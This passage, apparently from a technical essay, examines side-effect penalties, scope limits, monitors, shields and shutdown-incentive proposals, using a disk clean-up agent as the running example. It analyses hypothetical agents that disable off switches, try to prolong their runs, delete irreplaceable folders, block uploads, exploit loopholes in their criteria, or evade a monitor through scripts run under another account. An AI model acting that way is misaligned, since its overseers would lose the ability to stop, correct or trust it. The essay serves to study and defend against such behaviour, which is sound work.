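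Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because of shutdown. Suppose the administrator is about to switch off the disk agent, and the agent can disable the command. If it does nothing, it will soon be off, so its attainable values for three auxiliary goals will all be 0. If it disables the command, those values might be 10, 6 and 8. A penalty that counts only losses would be 0, because no value fell, while one that averages all changes would be 8.

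In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated world with an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility. Agents penalised for every change left it alone. They add that the result does not hold in another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the run.

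A penalty that counts every change can still be too small if the comparison is made too early. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible from the next step, including by disabling the switch then. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, and the agent has two chances to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first chance has a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still have disabled it at the second. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The rollouts described earlier correct this by simulating doing nothing until the shutdown has happened.

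Counting every change gives the agent less reason to improve anything, a disadvantage Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. This seems worth accepting for a system that could resist shutdown, but counting only losses makes more sense for a script that can't affect its own off switch.

### Choosing λ for the disk agent

Suppose the designer gives the disk agent three auxiliary goals: restoring the project folder, uploading files and running backups. Suppose also that the task reward is 3 for compressing the logs and 5 for deleting the folder, perhaps because compression slows the server. The table shows how well the agent could achieve each goal after each action.

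| Action | Restore the folder | Upload files | Run backups | Mean change | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress the logs | 10 | 7 | 8 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Delete the project folder | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4.67 | 5 |

The agent picks the action with the highest reward after the penalty. Compression scores 3 − 0.33λ, deletion scores 5 − 4.67λ and doing nothing scores 0. The agent therefore deletes the folder if λ is below about 0.46, compresses the logs if λ is between 0.46 and 9, and does nothing if λ is above 9.

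If the penalty counted only losses, it would be 0 for compression and 3.33 for deletion. The agent would delete the folder if λ was below 0.6 and compress the logs if λ was higher, so setting λ far too high would do no harm here.

The effect of a given λ depends on the rest of the formula. The 2019 version of attainable utility preservation adds up the changes and divides the sum by the total value attainable after the no-op, which is 24 here. This keeps the penalty the same if the designer doubles all the auxiliary rewards, but it moves the two thresholds to about 3.7 and 72. If the designer instead kept the average and added 97 goals that neither action affects, the thresholds would be about 15 and 300.

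Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If λ started at 20, the agent would do nothing until λ fell below 9, and then it would start compressing logs. The designer could stop there, with λ still far above the value at which the agent deletes the folder.

The method works only if a harmless action becomes worthwhile before a harmful one as λ falls. If there are no logs to compress, the agent's first action is to delete the folder, at about 1.07. A weight of 0.8 would therefore pass a test with logs available, but the agent would delete the folder as soon as there were none. Any weight between 1.07 and 9 works in both situations. Designers should test λ in situations where the only way to complete the task is a bad one, and expect the agent to refuse.

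### Early tests in small worlds

The first comparisons, from 2018 to 2020, used small grids with a few moving objects. Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids, each with a different possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet from reaching somebody. An agent passed if it got the best available outcome without causing the side effect.

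| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, every change | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, without looking ahead | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

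Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counted only losses, and the vase test because it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it counted every change and used their stepwise baseline, so the results don't establish that goals are a better basis than situations.

They created the auxiliary goals by assigning random rewards to the states of each world. They used 30 goals by default, but five were enough. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects".

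Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in 2020. In one puzzle, the agent had to collect coins, which disappeared for good, without trapping boxes against the walls. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state lost that reward as soon as it took a coin. It then had no reason to avoid trapping the boxes, so it trapped them. With two boxes, it caused two side effects per run, as many as an agent with no extra reward. An agent using the exact future-task method caused none.

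The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values could handle the larger puzzle, but it still averaged 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The network also caused a few side effects in simpler worlds where the exact method caused none. Estimating the values for a system as large as a server would be much harder.

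### Larger tests in SafeLife

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours and simple patterns can develop unpredictably. Its worlds can have billions of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced the game as a test for side effects in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They judged that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

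*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward did not depend on the green patterns. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have existed without the agent.

They generated a single auxiliary goal automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then usually trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. If λ was too high too early, the agent could learn to do nothing.

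The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

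A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state limited side effects at least as well in some of the static worlds, but the agent earned less reward. In the world where new cells appeared at random, this penalty usually left the agent wandering and earning no reward.

These results are encouraging, but not very stable. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same method caused just over half the side effects of an agent without a penalty, rather than 27.8%. Turner and colleagues found that performance depended on which worlds the game generated. The main tests also used the worlds in which the agents had trained. When the researchers trained agents on more worlds, side effects tended to increase, although they stayed below those of an agent without a penalty. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

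*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because earlier work on side effects had mostly stayed in simple grids. In robotics, *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) develops an idea similar to the future-tasks approach, in which a robot planning its present task also considers the expected effort of later ones. In one example, the robot has to clear a block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts it on the blue region, where the next task needs space, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts it somewhere else, which takes slightly more effort at first. This approach covers only side effects that make the robot's own later tasks harder.

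*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts attainable utility to agents for which nobody can calculate Q-values. Its penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where each qᵢ can be any numerical score, such as a rating from a smaller AI model. For the disk agent, one score might estimate how likely users are to miss the affected files. This is much easier to apply to a language model, but a reviewer that gives deletion and the no-op the same score contributes no penalty.

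### Adjusting λ while the agent runs

A designer who doesn't know the right λ can let it change in response to the agent's mistakes. After each run, an observer records a loss ℓ of 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there wasn't, and the weight changes by

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target violation rate and η sets the size of the adjustments. λ therefore rises by η(1 − α) after a violation and falls by ηα after a safe run. With α at 1%, one violation raises λ by as much as 99 safe runs lower it.

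The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), where it has the opposite sign, so a lower λ is more cautious. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moving through a crowd changes how much it avoids people based on how close it has recently come to them.

The guarantee requires there to be some weight, λ̄, above which violations stop. Adding up the changes over T runs shows that λ has risen by η times the number of violations minus αT. Because λ can't climb more than one step past λ̄, the number of violations is at most

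αT + (λ̄ − λ₁)/η + 1

where λ₁ is the starting weight, which should be no more than one step above λ̄. The last two terms don't grow with T, so the violation rate eventually falls to α or below. The proof makes no assumptions about probabilities. It holds even if an adversary chooses the agent's inputs, or if the agent changes them itself, which makes it unusually suitable for a continuous system. Lekeufack and colleagues also allow for a delay before caution takes effect, since a moving robot may need several steps to change course.

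*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves that its penalty meets the requirement if there are finitely many situations and actions, every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero, and the baseline never causes a violation. Under these conditions, a high enough λ makes the agent always choose the baseline.

The last two conditions can both fail in the disk example. Copying a colleague's private files into a hidden folder might leave all three attainable values unchanged. In that case the copying would have no penalty, and no choice of λ could prevent it. If missing the 800 GB target counts as a violation, doing nothing is no longer safe.

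Even when the conditions hold, the rule can let the agent keep deleting irreplaceable folders, which its users may not expect. Suppose every hour the agent has new logs to compress and another such folder it could delete, with the same values as before. Only deletions count as violations, α is 1%, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.4. The agent deletes a folder in the first hour, which raises λ to 0.499. It then compresses logs while λ falls by 0.001 an hour, until it deletes another folder in hour 40. After that, it deletes one every 100 hours. In a year it deletes 89 folders, exactly as many as the theorem allows.

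Starting with a higher λ only delays the first deletion. If λ starts at 9, the agent compresses logs for almost a year and then deletes its first folder in hour 8,540. The rule keeps lowering λ until something goes wrong, whereas the designer who lowered it by hand would have stopped as soon as the agent did useful work.

The size of η matters too. With η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.4, the agent deletes seven folders in the first seven hours before λ rises enough to stop it. With η = 10, the first deletion raises λ so far that the agent does nothing for about half a day. In the simulations by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot whose λ adjusted too slowly collided with people.

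A minimum value for λ would help. If λ could never fall below 2, the disk agent wouldn't delete any folders, and the theorem would still apply. But choosing that minimum takes much the same knowledge as choosing a fixed λ, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The theorem limits a rate, so, like the average failure rates discussed earlier, it permits a single catastrophe. The loss in one run is at most 1, even if the agent wipes the entire server, and λ rises only afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. The method seems good for limiting how often compression slows the server but bad for protecting irreplaceable files.

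### Objections to impact measures

All of these measures depend on what the designer chooses to count. If the disk agent's only auxiliary goal were running backups, neither compression nor deletion would have a penalty, and the agent would delete the folder at every λ. The usual solution is to use random goals. These worked in the small worlds, where each goal gave a reward to every one of a few dozen states, so almost any lasting change affected it. Turner and colleagues note that learning such goals in SafeLife would take an extreme amount of data. When they tried a random goal based on a simplified view of the screen, it worked well on one task and only slightly reduced side effects on the other three. Using four or eight goals instead of one gave worse results, which they couldn't explain.

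A more promising reply is to base the penalty on relevant goals. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When it later gets a more ambitious task, its penalty can use those three goals, so it has a reason to avoid breaking vases, making a mess or damaging equipment. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest learning from human feedback which future tasks are likely. For the disk, the operators could list what people do with the server.

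To handle the chaotic environments discussed earlier, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world in coarse terms, so that trivial differences disappear. Lindner and colleagues reply that small disturbances can grow until they affect even coarse features, such as the weather, and that a capable system may benefit from a more detailed description than its designers gave it. They add that the problem is less serious when only unusual actions have such large effects, since preventing those actions interferes less with normal work.

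Measuring what an agent can still achieve partly avoids this objection. Changing which day it rains leaves most goals about as achievable as before, whereas a hurricane would make many much harder. The SafeLife results give this some support, since the attainable-utility agent did well in the world with random new cells, where penalizing any difference from the starting state failed. But the agent has to predict these effects on its goals correctly, which gets harder as the world becomes more chaotic.

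The measures can also penalise benefits. In the disk example, compression is penalised only because it makes uploads easier, which is the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues argue that a measure can't separate good effects from bad ones by size alone and needs some notion of value. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for easier uploads, but also the penalty for resisting shutdown. A designer could count only losses for goals that concern users, and every change for goals that concern the agent's own power. That seems sensible for the disk, though someone has to decide which goals belong in which group.

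Human values therefore enter the penalty through the choice of goals, their weights and λ, which is a good objection to any claim that impact can be measured without values. Lindner and colleagues describe the penalty as a rough substitute for the part of the reward that covers everything outside the task. It relies on the assumption that the existing state tends to reflect what people want, which is often wrong about particular objects. If the 80 GB folder held only junk, the goal of restoring it would still add 3.33 to the penalty for deleting it.

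The defence of this penalty is that it requires much less information from the designer than a complete list of harms would. An administrator can list three goals in a minute (restore files, upload files and run backups), and these also cover damage the administrator never thought of, such as a corrupted file index. They don't cover privacy, and an agent can sometimes lower its measured penalty without reducing its real effects. I would use such a penalty to choose between actions the agent is already allowed to take, and rely on file permissions to protect the project folder.

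## Setting limits on actions, resources and time

A hard limit rules an action out instead of penalizing it. For example, a file permission protects the project folder whatever the value of λ, and however much reward the agent could earn by deleting the folder. A written scope sets hard limits on the agent's actions, objects, resources and time. It also lists the side effects that the operators will tolerate and the situations in which the agent has to ask.

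### A scope for the disk agent

The operators might give the disk agent this scope for one week:

| Part of the scope | Limit |
|---|---|
| Actions | Read disk usage and file sizes; compress files; remove an original once its compressed copy passes a test; message the administrator |
| Objects | Files in the log folder that nobody has changed for seven days |
| Resources | One compression job an hour, at most 20 GB of temporary space, no money, no subagents |
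| Time | 168 hourly runs, the last one starting on Monday at 08:00 and ending by 09:00 |
| Tolerated effects | Staff must unpack old logs before reading them; the server may be slow for ten minutes an hour |
| Stop and ask | No permitted action would get the disk under 800 GB by the next check, or the disk will fill within 48 hours even if the agent does everything it may |

Like a frame condition, the scope rules out anything it doesn't list. The condition on removing originals protects the logs if someone stops the agent halfway through a job. At worst, the interruption leaves an unfinished copy of up to 20 GB, which the administrator can delete.

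An agent's scope can widen over a long run without anyone editing it. Barke and Murali collect several rules that would prevent this. A subagent may hold only permissions that its parent held when the subagent started. No agent may use a revoked permission. An approval works only once, so the agent can't treat the administrator's consent to delete one folder as consent to delete another. They expect that tracking permissions through long chains of delegation will be difficult.

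### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a principle about scope in September 2025, comparing the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) requires the user and the assistant to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The assistant may not start subagents, acquire resources or modify itself without explicit authorisation, and any subagents must work under the same scope and obey requests to stop.

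The assistant has to stay within the scope even if leaving it seems best for the user. If it can't finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything.

OpenAI suggests recording each scope as data, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on the tools and additional details. Most of the disk agent's scope fits the first four fields. The tolerated effects and the conditions for asking would probably go under additional details, which is free text, so a program couldn't enforce them in that form. The 48-hour condition would be better written as code, since checking it requires only the disk's usage, the upload rate and the space the agent can free.

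OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything. If the disk agent asked before every run, the administrator would get 168 requests a week and would probably soon stop reading them.

The Model Spec differs from a file permission mainly because it is addressed to the model. OpenAI wants the recorded scope to help its platform with enforcement, but much still depends on whether training has made the model comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully comply.

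OpenAI published a reorganised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. In the 2025 edition it was a root-level principle, which nobody could override in a conversation, whereas users and developers could explicitly override user-level principles.

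Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two editions similar in practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. The change of level still gives the disk's operators a reason to keep the ban on deletion in the operating system, where an instruction to the model can't lift it.

### Hard limits and penalties

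A penalty can stop working when the designer changes the reward. With λ at 2, the values in the previous section give compression a score of 2.33 and deletion a score of −4.33, so the agent compresses the logs. If the designer later makes the task ten times as valuable and forgets to raise λ, the scores become 29.33 and 40.67, and the agent deletes the folder. A ban on deletion would still hold after this change, and would also hold if the impact measure were wrong or the agent had found a way to lower its measured impact.

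Hard limits are therefore better where a single violation is unacceptable and the boundary is easy to state, but worse where harm is a matter of degree. Under the ten-minute limit, the agent has no reason to prefer a job that slows the server for one minute over one that slows it for nine. It also can't run an eleven-minute job that would stop the disk from filling. A small penalty for each minute would give the agent a reason to choose the shorter job, and the operators could combine it with a higher limit, say 30 minutes, to block fewer useful jobs.

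A limit can also be in the wrong place. An agent restricted to the log folder can't clean up 200 GB of useless crash reports that someone's program leaves outside it, but may compress the meeting minutes that someone else keeps inside it.

Another option is to limit the average. In a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman described in a 1999 book, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected value of another quantity, such as minutes of slowdown, under a cap. Suppose each compression job slows the server for 20 minutes and the cap is an average of ten minutes an hour. The agent can comply by running a job every other hour, even though each job would break a hard limit of ten minutes. The cap works much like a penalty whose weight the algorithm calculates, so it suits slowdowns better than deletions.

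Hard limits are also difficult to apply under uncertainty, because nearly every action on a real server has some tiny chance of damaging a file. A literal ban on any risk of damage would leave the agent with almost nothing it could do. Barke and Murali include a weaker rule, which keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a chosen number. That number has to cover the whole run, for the reasons given earlier.

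### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitoring program can enforce by stopping a system before it breaks one. The monitor has access only to the current run up to the present. It can therefore enforce only trace properties, which are rules that each run satisfies or breaks on its own, and only those whose violation happens at a definite moment that nothing later can undo.

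| Rule for the disk agent | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file that has no other copy | Yes | The monitor can stop the agent just before the deletion |
| Take no action after Monday at 09:00 | Yes | The monitor needs only a clock |
| Eventually compress every old log | No | However long the agent delays, it could still do it later |
| Keep the mean slowdown across all possible runs under ten minutes | No | The answer depends on runs the monitor can't see |
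| Never let the disk fill up | No | Users can fill the disk after the agent has stopped |

Schneider described such monitors as simple machines that move between a few states. To enforce the condition on removing originals, the monitor would label each log "no copy", "copy written" or "copy tested", and would allow the agent to remove the original only when the label was "copy tested", regardless of the agent's reason for removing it.

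A monitor can enforce a limit only if the violation happens at a definite moment and the monitor can prevent it. In the last row of the table, the monitor can't prevent the violation because stopping the agent doesn't stop its users. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt the system. Such a monitor could, for example, remove an unfinished copy after stopping the agent.

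These limits depend on the agent acting only through the monitor. If the agent can schedule a script that runs under another account, the monitor may never detect what the script deletes. The agent must not be able to edit the monitor either, so the two need separate accounts.

### Computing a shield

If a monitor intervenes only at the last moment, every remaining choice may break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues, describes a monitor called a shield that is designed to prevent this. Before the agent runs, an algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. During the run, the shield blocks any action that might take the agent out of that set.

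To find the set, the algorithm starts with W₀, all the states that obey the rule, and repeatedly removes states:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which at least one action is certain to keep the system in Wₖ

The action has to work whatever other people do. In a finite model, the algorithm eventually stops removing states, and the states that remain are the ones from which the agent can stay safe forever.

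Suppose the operators add their own archive server to the disk agent's scope. An archiving job takes an hour, frees 30 GB and needs 20 GB of temporary space while it runs. Users add up to 20 GB an hour, and there are always enough old files to archive. The rule is that files and temporary space together must never need more than the disk's 1,000 GB.

| Round | Disk levels that remain | What the algorithm finds |
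|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1,000 GB | These levels obey the rule now |
| 1 | Up to 980 GB | Above 980, waiting could overfill the disk and archiving lacks temporary space |
| 2 | Up to 960 GB | Above 960, waiting could lead to a level above 980, and archiving still lacks space |
| 3 | Up to 960 GB | From 960, archiving needs at most 1,000 GB during the job and leaves at most 950 |

The shield therefore lets the agent wait or archive when the disk holds up to 940 GB, but only archive between 940 and 960 GB. A monitor that checked just one hour ahead would let the agent wait at 950 GB, because the disk couldn't overfill in that hour. The disk might then reach 970 GB, where archiving could need 1,010 GB. The agent could only wait, and an hour later, at 990 GB, it might have no safe action.

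Alshiekh and colleagues consider shields that either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the guarantee comes from the shield, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands. One of their test problems was a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, much like the disk.

The guarantee depends on the upload rate assumed in the model. If someone uploads 60 GB in an hour, a disk already holding 960 GB can overflow whatever the shield does. The designer can assume a higher rate, but then the agent has to archive earlier, and at 40 GB an hour it couldn't keep up.

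### When the goal and the scope conflict

Suppose that without the archive server, the agent can free 15 GB an hour by compressing logs while users add 20 GB. Disk usage then grows by at least 5 GB an hour, so the last 150 GB fill within 30 hours, whatever the agent does within its scope. The agent also can't bring usage below 800 GB at any check. The shield algorithm would remove every disk level, because even an empty disk would fill within 200 hours.

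This is useful to know before the agent starts, and it also depends on how long the agent has to run. Ignoring temporary space, a disk that starts with 880 GB or less in use can last a day, so the operators could still have a shield for a one-day run that starts at 850 GB. To last the whole week, the disk would have to start at 160 GB or less.

The specification has to state which requirement gives way. For this disk, the operators could rank them:

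1. Never delete an only copy or write to another team's disk.
2. Keep uploads open for as long as there is space.
3. Keep the disk under 800 GB.

If an agent can't meet a storage target within its limits, it should compress what it can, leave the target unmet and ask for help. If the target took priority over the limits, an agent with the necessary permissions would have a reason to delete a project folder or block uploads.

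Asking helps only if somebody answers in time. If the problem starts at 17:00 on a Friday, the disk will fill at 23:00 on Saturday, but the administrator won't be back until 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours after the message. The disk would last until then only if it had no more than 680 GB on it on Friday. The operators need either someone on call or a fallback that they approve in advance, such as letting the agent use the archive server if nobody replies within 12 hours.

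OpenAI's Model Spec gives the scope priority over the task, and under the 2025 edition the model should do nothing if two root-level principles conflict. That default is sensible for a chat assistant, but in the disk example doing nothing would cause the failure after seven and a half hours instead of 30, so the fallback has to be a specific action.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

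The limits so far restrict what the agent can do. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter instead try to remove its reasons for affecting the wider world. Their agent talks to a human operator inside a sealed room. The operator gives it rewards during an episode of fixed maximum length, which ends if the operator opens the door. The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode.

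The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it can't earn any more reward in that episode. So although the operator may carry its advice outside, the agent gains nothing from what happens there. It might still manipulate the operator to get a higher score, but it has no use for money or computers outside the room.

The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and it could get this wrong. Two models might fit its experience equally well, one in which the reward is whatever the operator types and another in which it depends on something that happens outside the room after the episode. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to affect the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that need less memory, assuming that a model of the outside world needs more than a model of the room. They also assume that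 the box doesn't leak and that the agent considers an accurate model among its candidates.

Under their assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as a human mentor who sometimes takes over to help it explore. They also prove that it very probably settles on a model under which it has no reason to affect the outside world. The theorem doesn't cover how many episodes this takes or what the agent does before then. The agent would also need an impractical amount of computing power.

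The disk agent can't work from a sealed room, but its operators could adapt the idea. Each week, an agent without access to the server would read a list of files and propose a clean-up plan. The administrator would score the plan and the episode would end before anyone carried out the plan. The agent would gain nothing by giving itself more space or a longer run. But its score would depend on how good the plan looked to the administrator, so a plan could score well despite a mistake that the administrator can't see.

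### Agents that have a reason to keep running

The disk agent's scope ends on Monday. With γ at 0.9, an agent that could go on passing every check would lose future rewards worth 9 by stopping, so it has a reason to extend its run. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown, but a prohibition doesn't remove the incentive. Three recent proposals aim to change the agent's goals.

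Elliott Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good week to a bad week and a good fortnight to a bad fortnight, but has no preference between a week and a fortnight. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that this condition and several others together imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

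Suppose the disk agent will probably stop after a week, but could spend one unit of reward to disable the stop command:

| Choice | Chance of one week | Value if it runs one week | Chance of two weeks | Value if it runs two weeks | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the command alone | 90% | 10 | 10% | 20 | 11 |
| Disable the command | 10% | 9 | 90% | 19 | 18 |

An ordinary agent disables the command because doing so is worth 18 and leaving it alone is worth 11. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Disabling the command is worth 9 instead of 10 for a week and 19 instead of 20 for a fortnight, so the agent leaves it alone. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave like this in small grid worlds by reducing the reward for run lengths that the agent has already chosen often.

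Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Suppose the agent has received a stop command that fails one time in a million. Plan A is worth 10 if the command works and 0 if it fails, while plan B is worth 8 if it works and 5 if it fails. Plan A is clearly better, since the command will almost certainly work. But if Thornley's agent weights the two lengths equally, it totals 10 for plan A and 13 for plan B, so it chooses plan B and gives up useful work to prepare for a future it will almost certainly not have.

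Hudson takes a different approach, first giving the agent a free way to refuse a stop command and then removing its reason to use it. In addition to its ordinary action, the agent chooses whether to accept commands (i = 1) or refuse them (i = 0). Its new reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0

Q(s, a₀) predicts how well the action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all commands, and δ is a small bonus for accepting them. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, and its objective ignores all later rewards. Long-term consequences affect its choice only through Q.

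In the disk example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the administrator will stop the agent after this hour. The agent can compress the logs now, or miss a check while it disables the stop command. If it can otherwise pass every check, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the logs and refuse commands | 10 | 10 |
| Compress the logs and accept commands | 5.5 | 10 + δ |
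| Disable the command first and refuse commands | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the command first and accept commands | 9 | 9 + δ |

If the designer banned refusal but kept the original goal, the agent would disable the command, because doing so would score 9 instead of 5.5. Rewarding the agent for obeying commands could lead it to provoke them. Under the transformed goal, the agent compresses the logs and accepts any command that arrives. It gets the bonus whether or not a command arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

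Hudson proves that this works for any original goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, as long as an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The agent takes the same ordinary actions under the new goal as under the old one, so it performs just as well until the first command. In Hudson's experiments, agents in grid worlds learned to accept shutdown. Instructions based on the same idea also made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

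The approach covers only commands that arrive through designated channels. It doesn't strictly discourage an action that blocks commands at no loss to the agent, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel causes the agent at least a slight loss. An extension covers new agents that the system creates. A more basic worry is that the designers must make refusal possible, or at least get reliable predictions of what would happen if it were. If training then produces some other goal by mistake, the agent may have a working way to refuse shutdown. The transformation also keeps the original goal's faults, so an agent that would block uploads to pass every check will still do so, though it will let the administrator stop it.

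Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives instead of relying on one: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task, in that order. Nayebi weights them so that no gain in a lower objective can make up for a loss in a higher one. The low-impact objective extends attainable utility preservation to agents that are unsure what situation they are in.

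In a simple weighted sum, deference can always outweigh the lower objectives only if their total value is limited. If the disk task is worth at most 10 and ignoring a stop command loses one point of deference, a weight of 11 on deference is enough. But a 5% chance of ignoring the command has an expected loss of only 0.55, so the agent would accept that risk for a larger gain in the task. The weight has to be large enough that even the smallest risk the designer wants to rule out has an expected loss greater than the most the task can gain.

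Nayebi proves that the agent defers correctly in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. For longer runs, including those in which the agent creates other agents, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned each objective with a small error and plans almost perfectly. That error is an average, so it can be small even if the agent makes a large mistake in a rare situation.

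Ranking low impact above the task can also stop the agent from doing the task at all. By the measure in the previous section, doing nothing has an impact of 0, compression 0.33 and deletion 4.67. If any reduction in impact outranks the task, the disk agent does nothing forever. The designer could ignore impacts below 1, which would allow compression and still rule out deletion, but the choice of threshold would then matter as much as the choice of λ did.

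Nayebi also considers attackers who can modify the agent. No algorithm can decide in general whether a modified agent will ever stop deferring, for much the same reason that no checker works for every program. Nayebi describes a class of cases in which a randomised check can certify in a reasonable time that a run with a fixed number of steps is safe.

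## Finding loopholes in the criterion and closing them

A loophole is behaviour that satisfies the written criterion but defeats its purpose. For example, the disk agent could keep the disk under 800 GB by blocking uploads, which would make the disk useless. Many criteria contain loopholes that cause no trouble for years because nothing searches hard enough to find them.

Suppose one clean-up plan in 100,000 exploits a loophole in the criterion, and every such plan scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A program that picks the highest-scoring of ten random plans will choose one of these plans about once in 10,000 runs. A program that maximises the same criterion better, by picking from a million random plans, will choose one more than 99.99% of the time.

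### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an objective that is correct about everything it covers but leaves some things out. The state of the world, s, has L attributes, such as free space or the number of old files that users can still recover. People prefer more of each, and their true utility is U(s). Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C rises with every attribute. The written objective covers only J of the L attributes, and the agent keeps increasing that objective.

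Suppose 100 GB of the disk is divided between free space (x GB) and old versions of users' files (y GB). Their combined value to users is √x + √y, but the objective includes only free space. At the start, 4 GB is free.

| Free space | Old versions | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 96 GB | 11.80 |
| 50 GB | 50 GB | 14.14 |
| 96 GB | 4 GB | 11.80 |
| 100 GB | 0 GB | 10.00 |

The agent helps at first, but after 50 GB the score keeps rising while users lose more than they gain. An operator who tested it for an hour or two would see users getting happier as the score rose, and might reasonably conclude that the objective was fine.

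Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, which may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if further increases in each attribute add less and less value for the resources they use. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. On the disk, the number of old versions can't fall below zero, so the value never drops below 10. An omitted attribute such as the other team's goodwill has no obvious floor.

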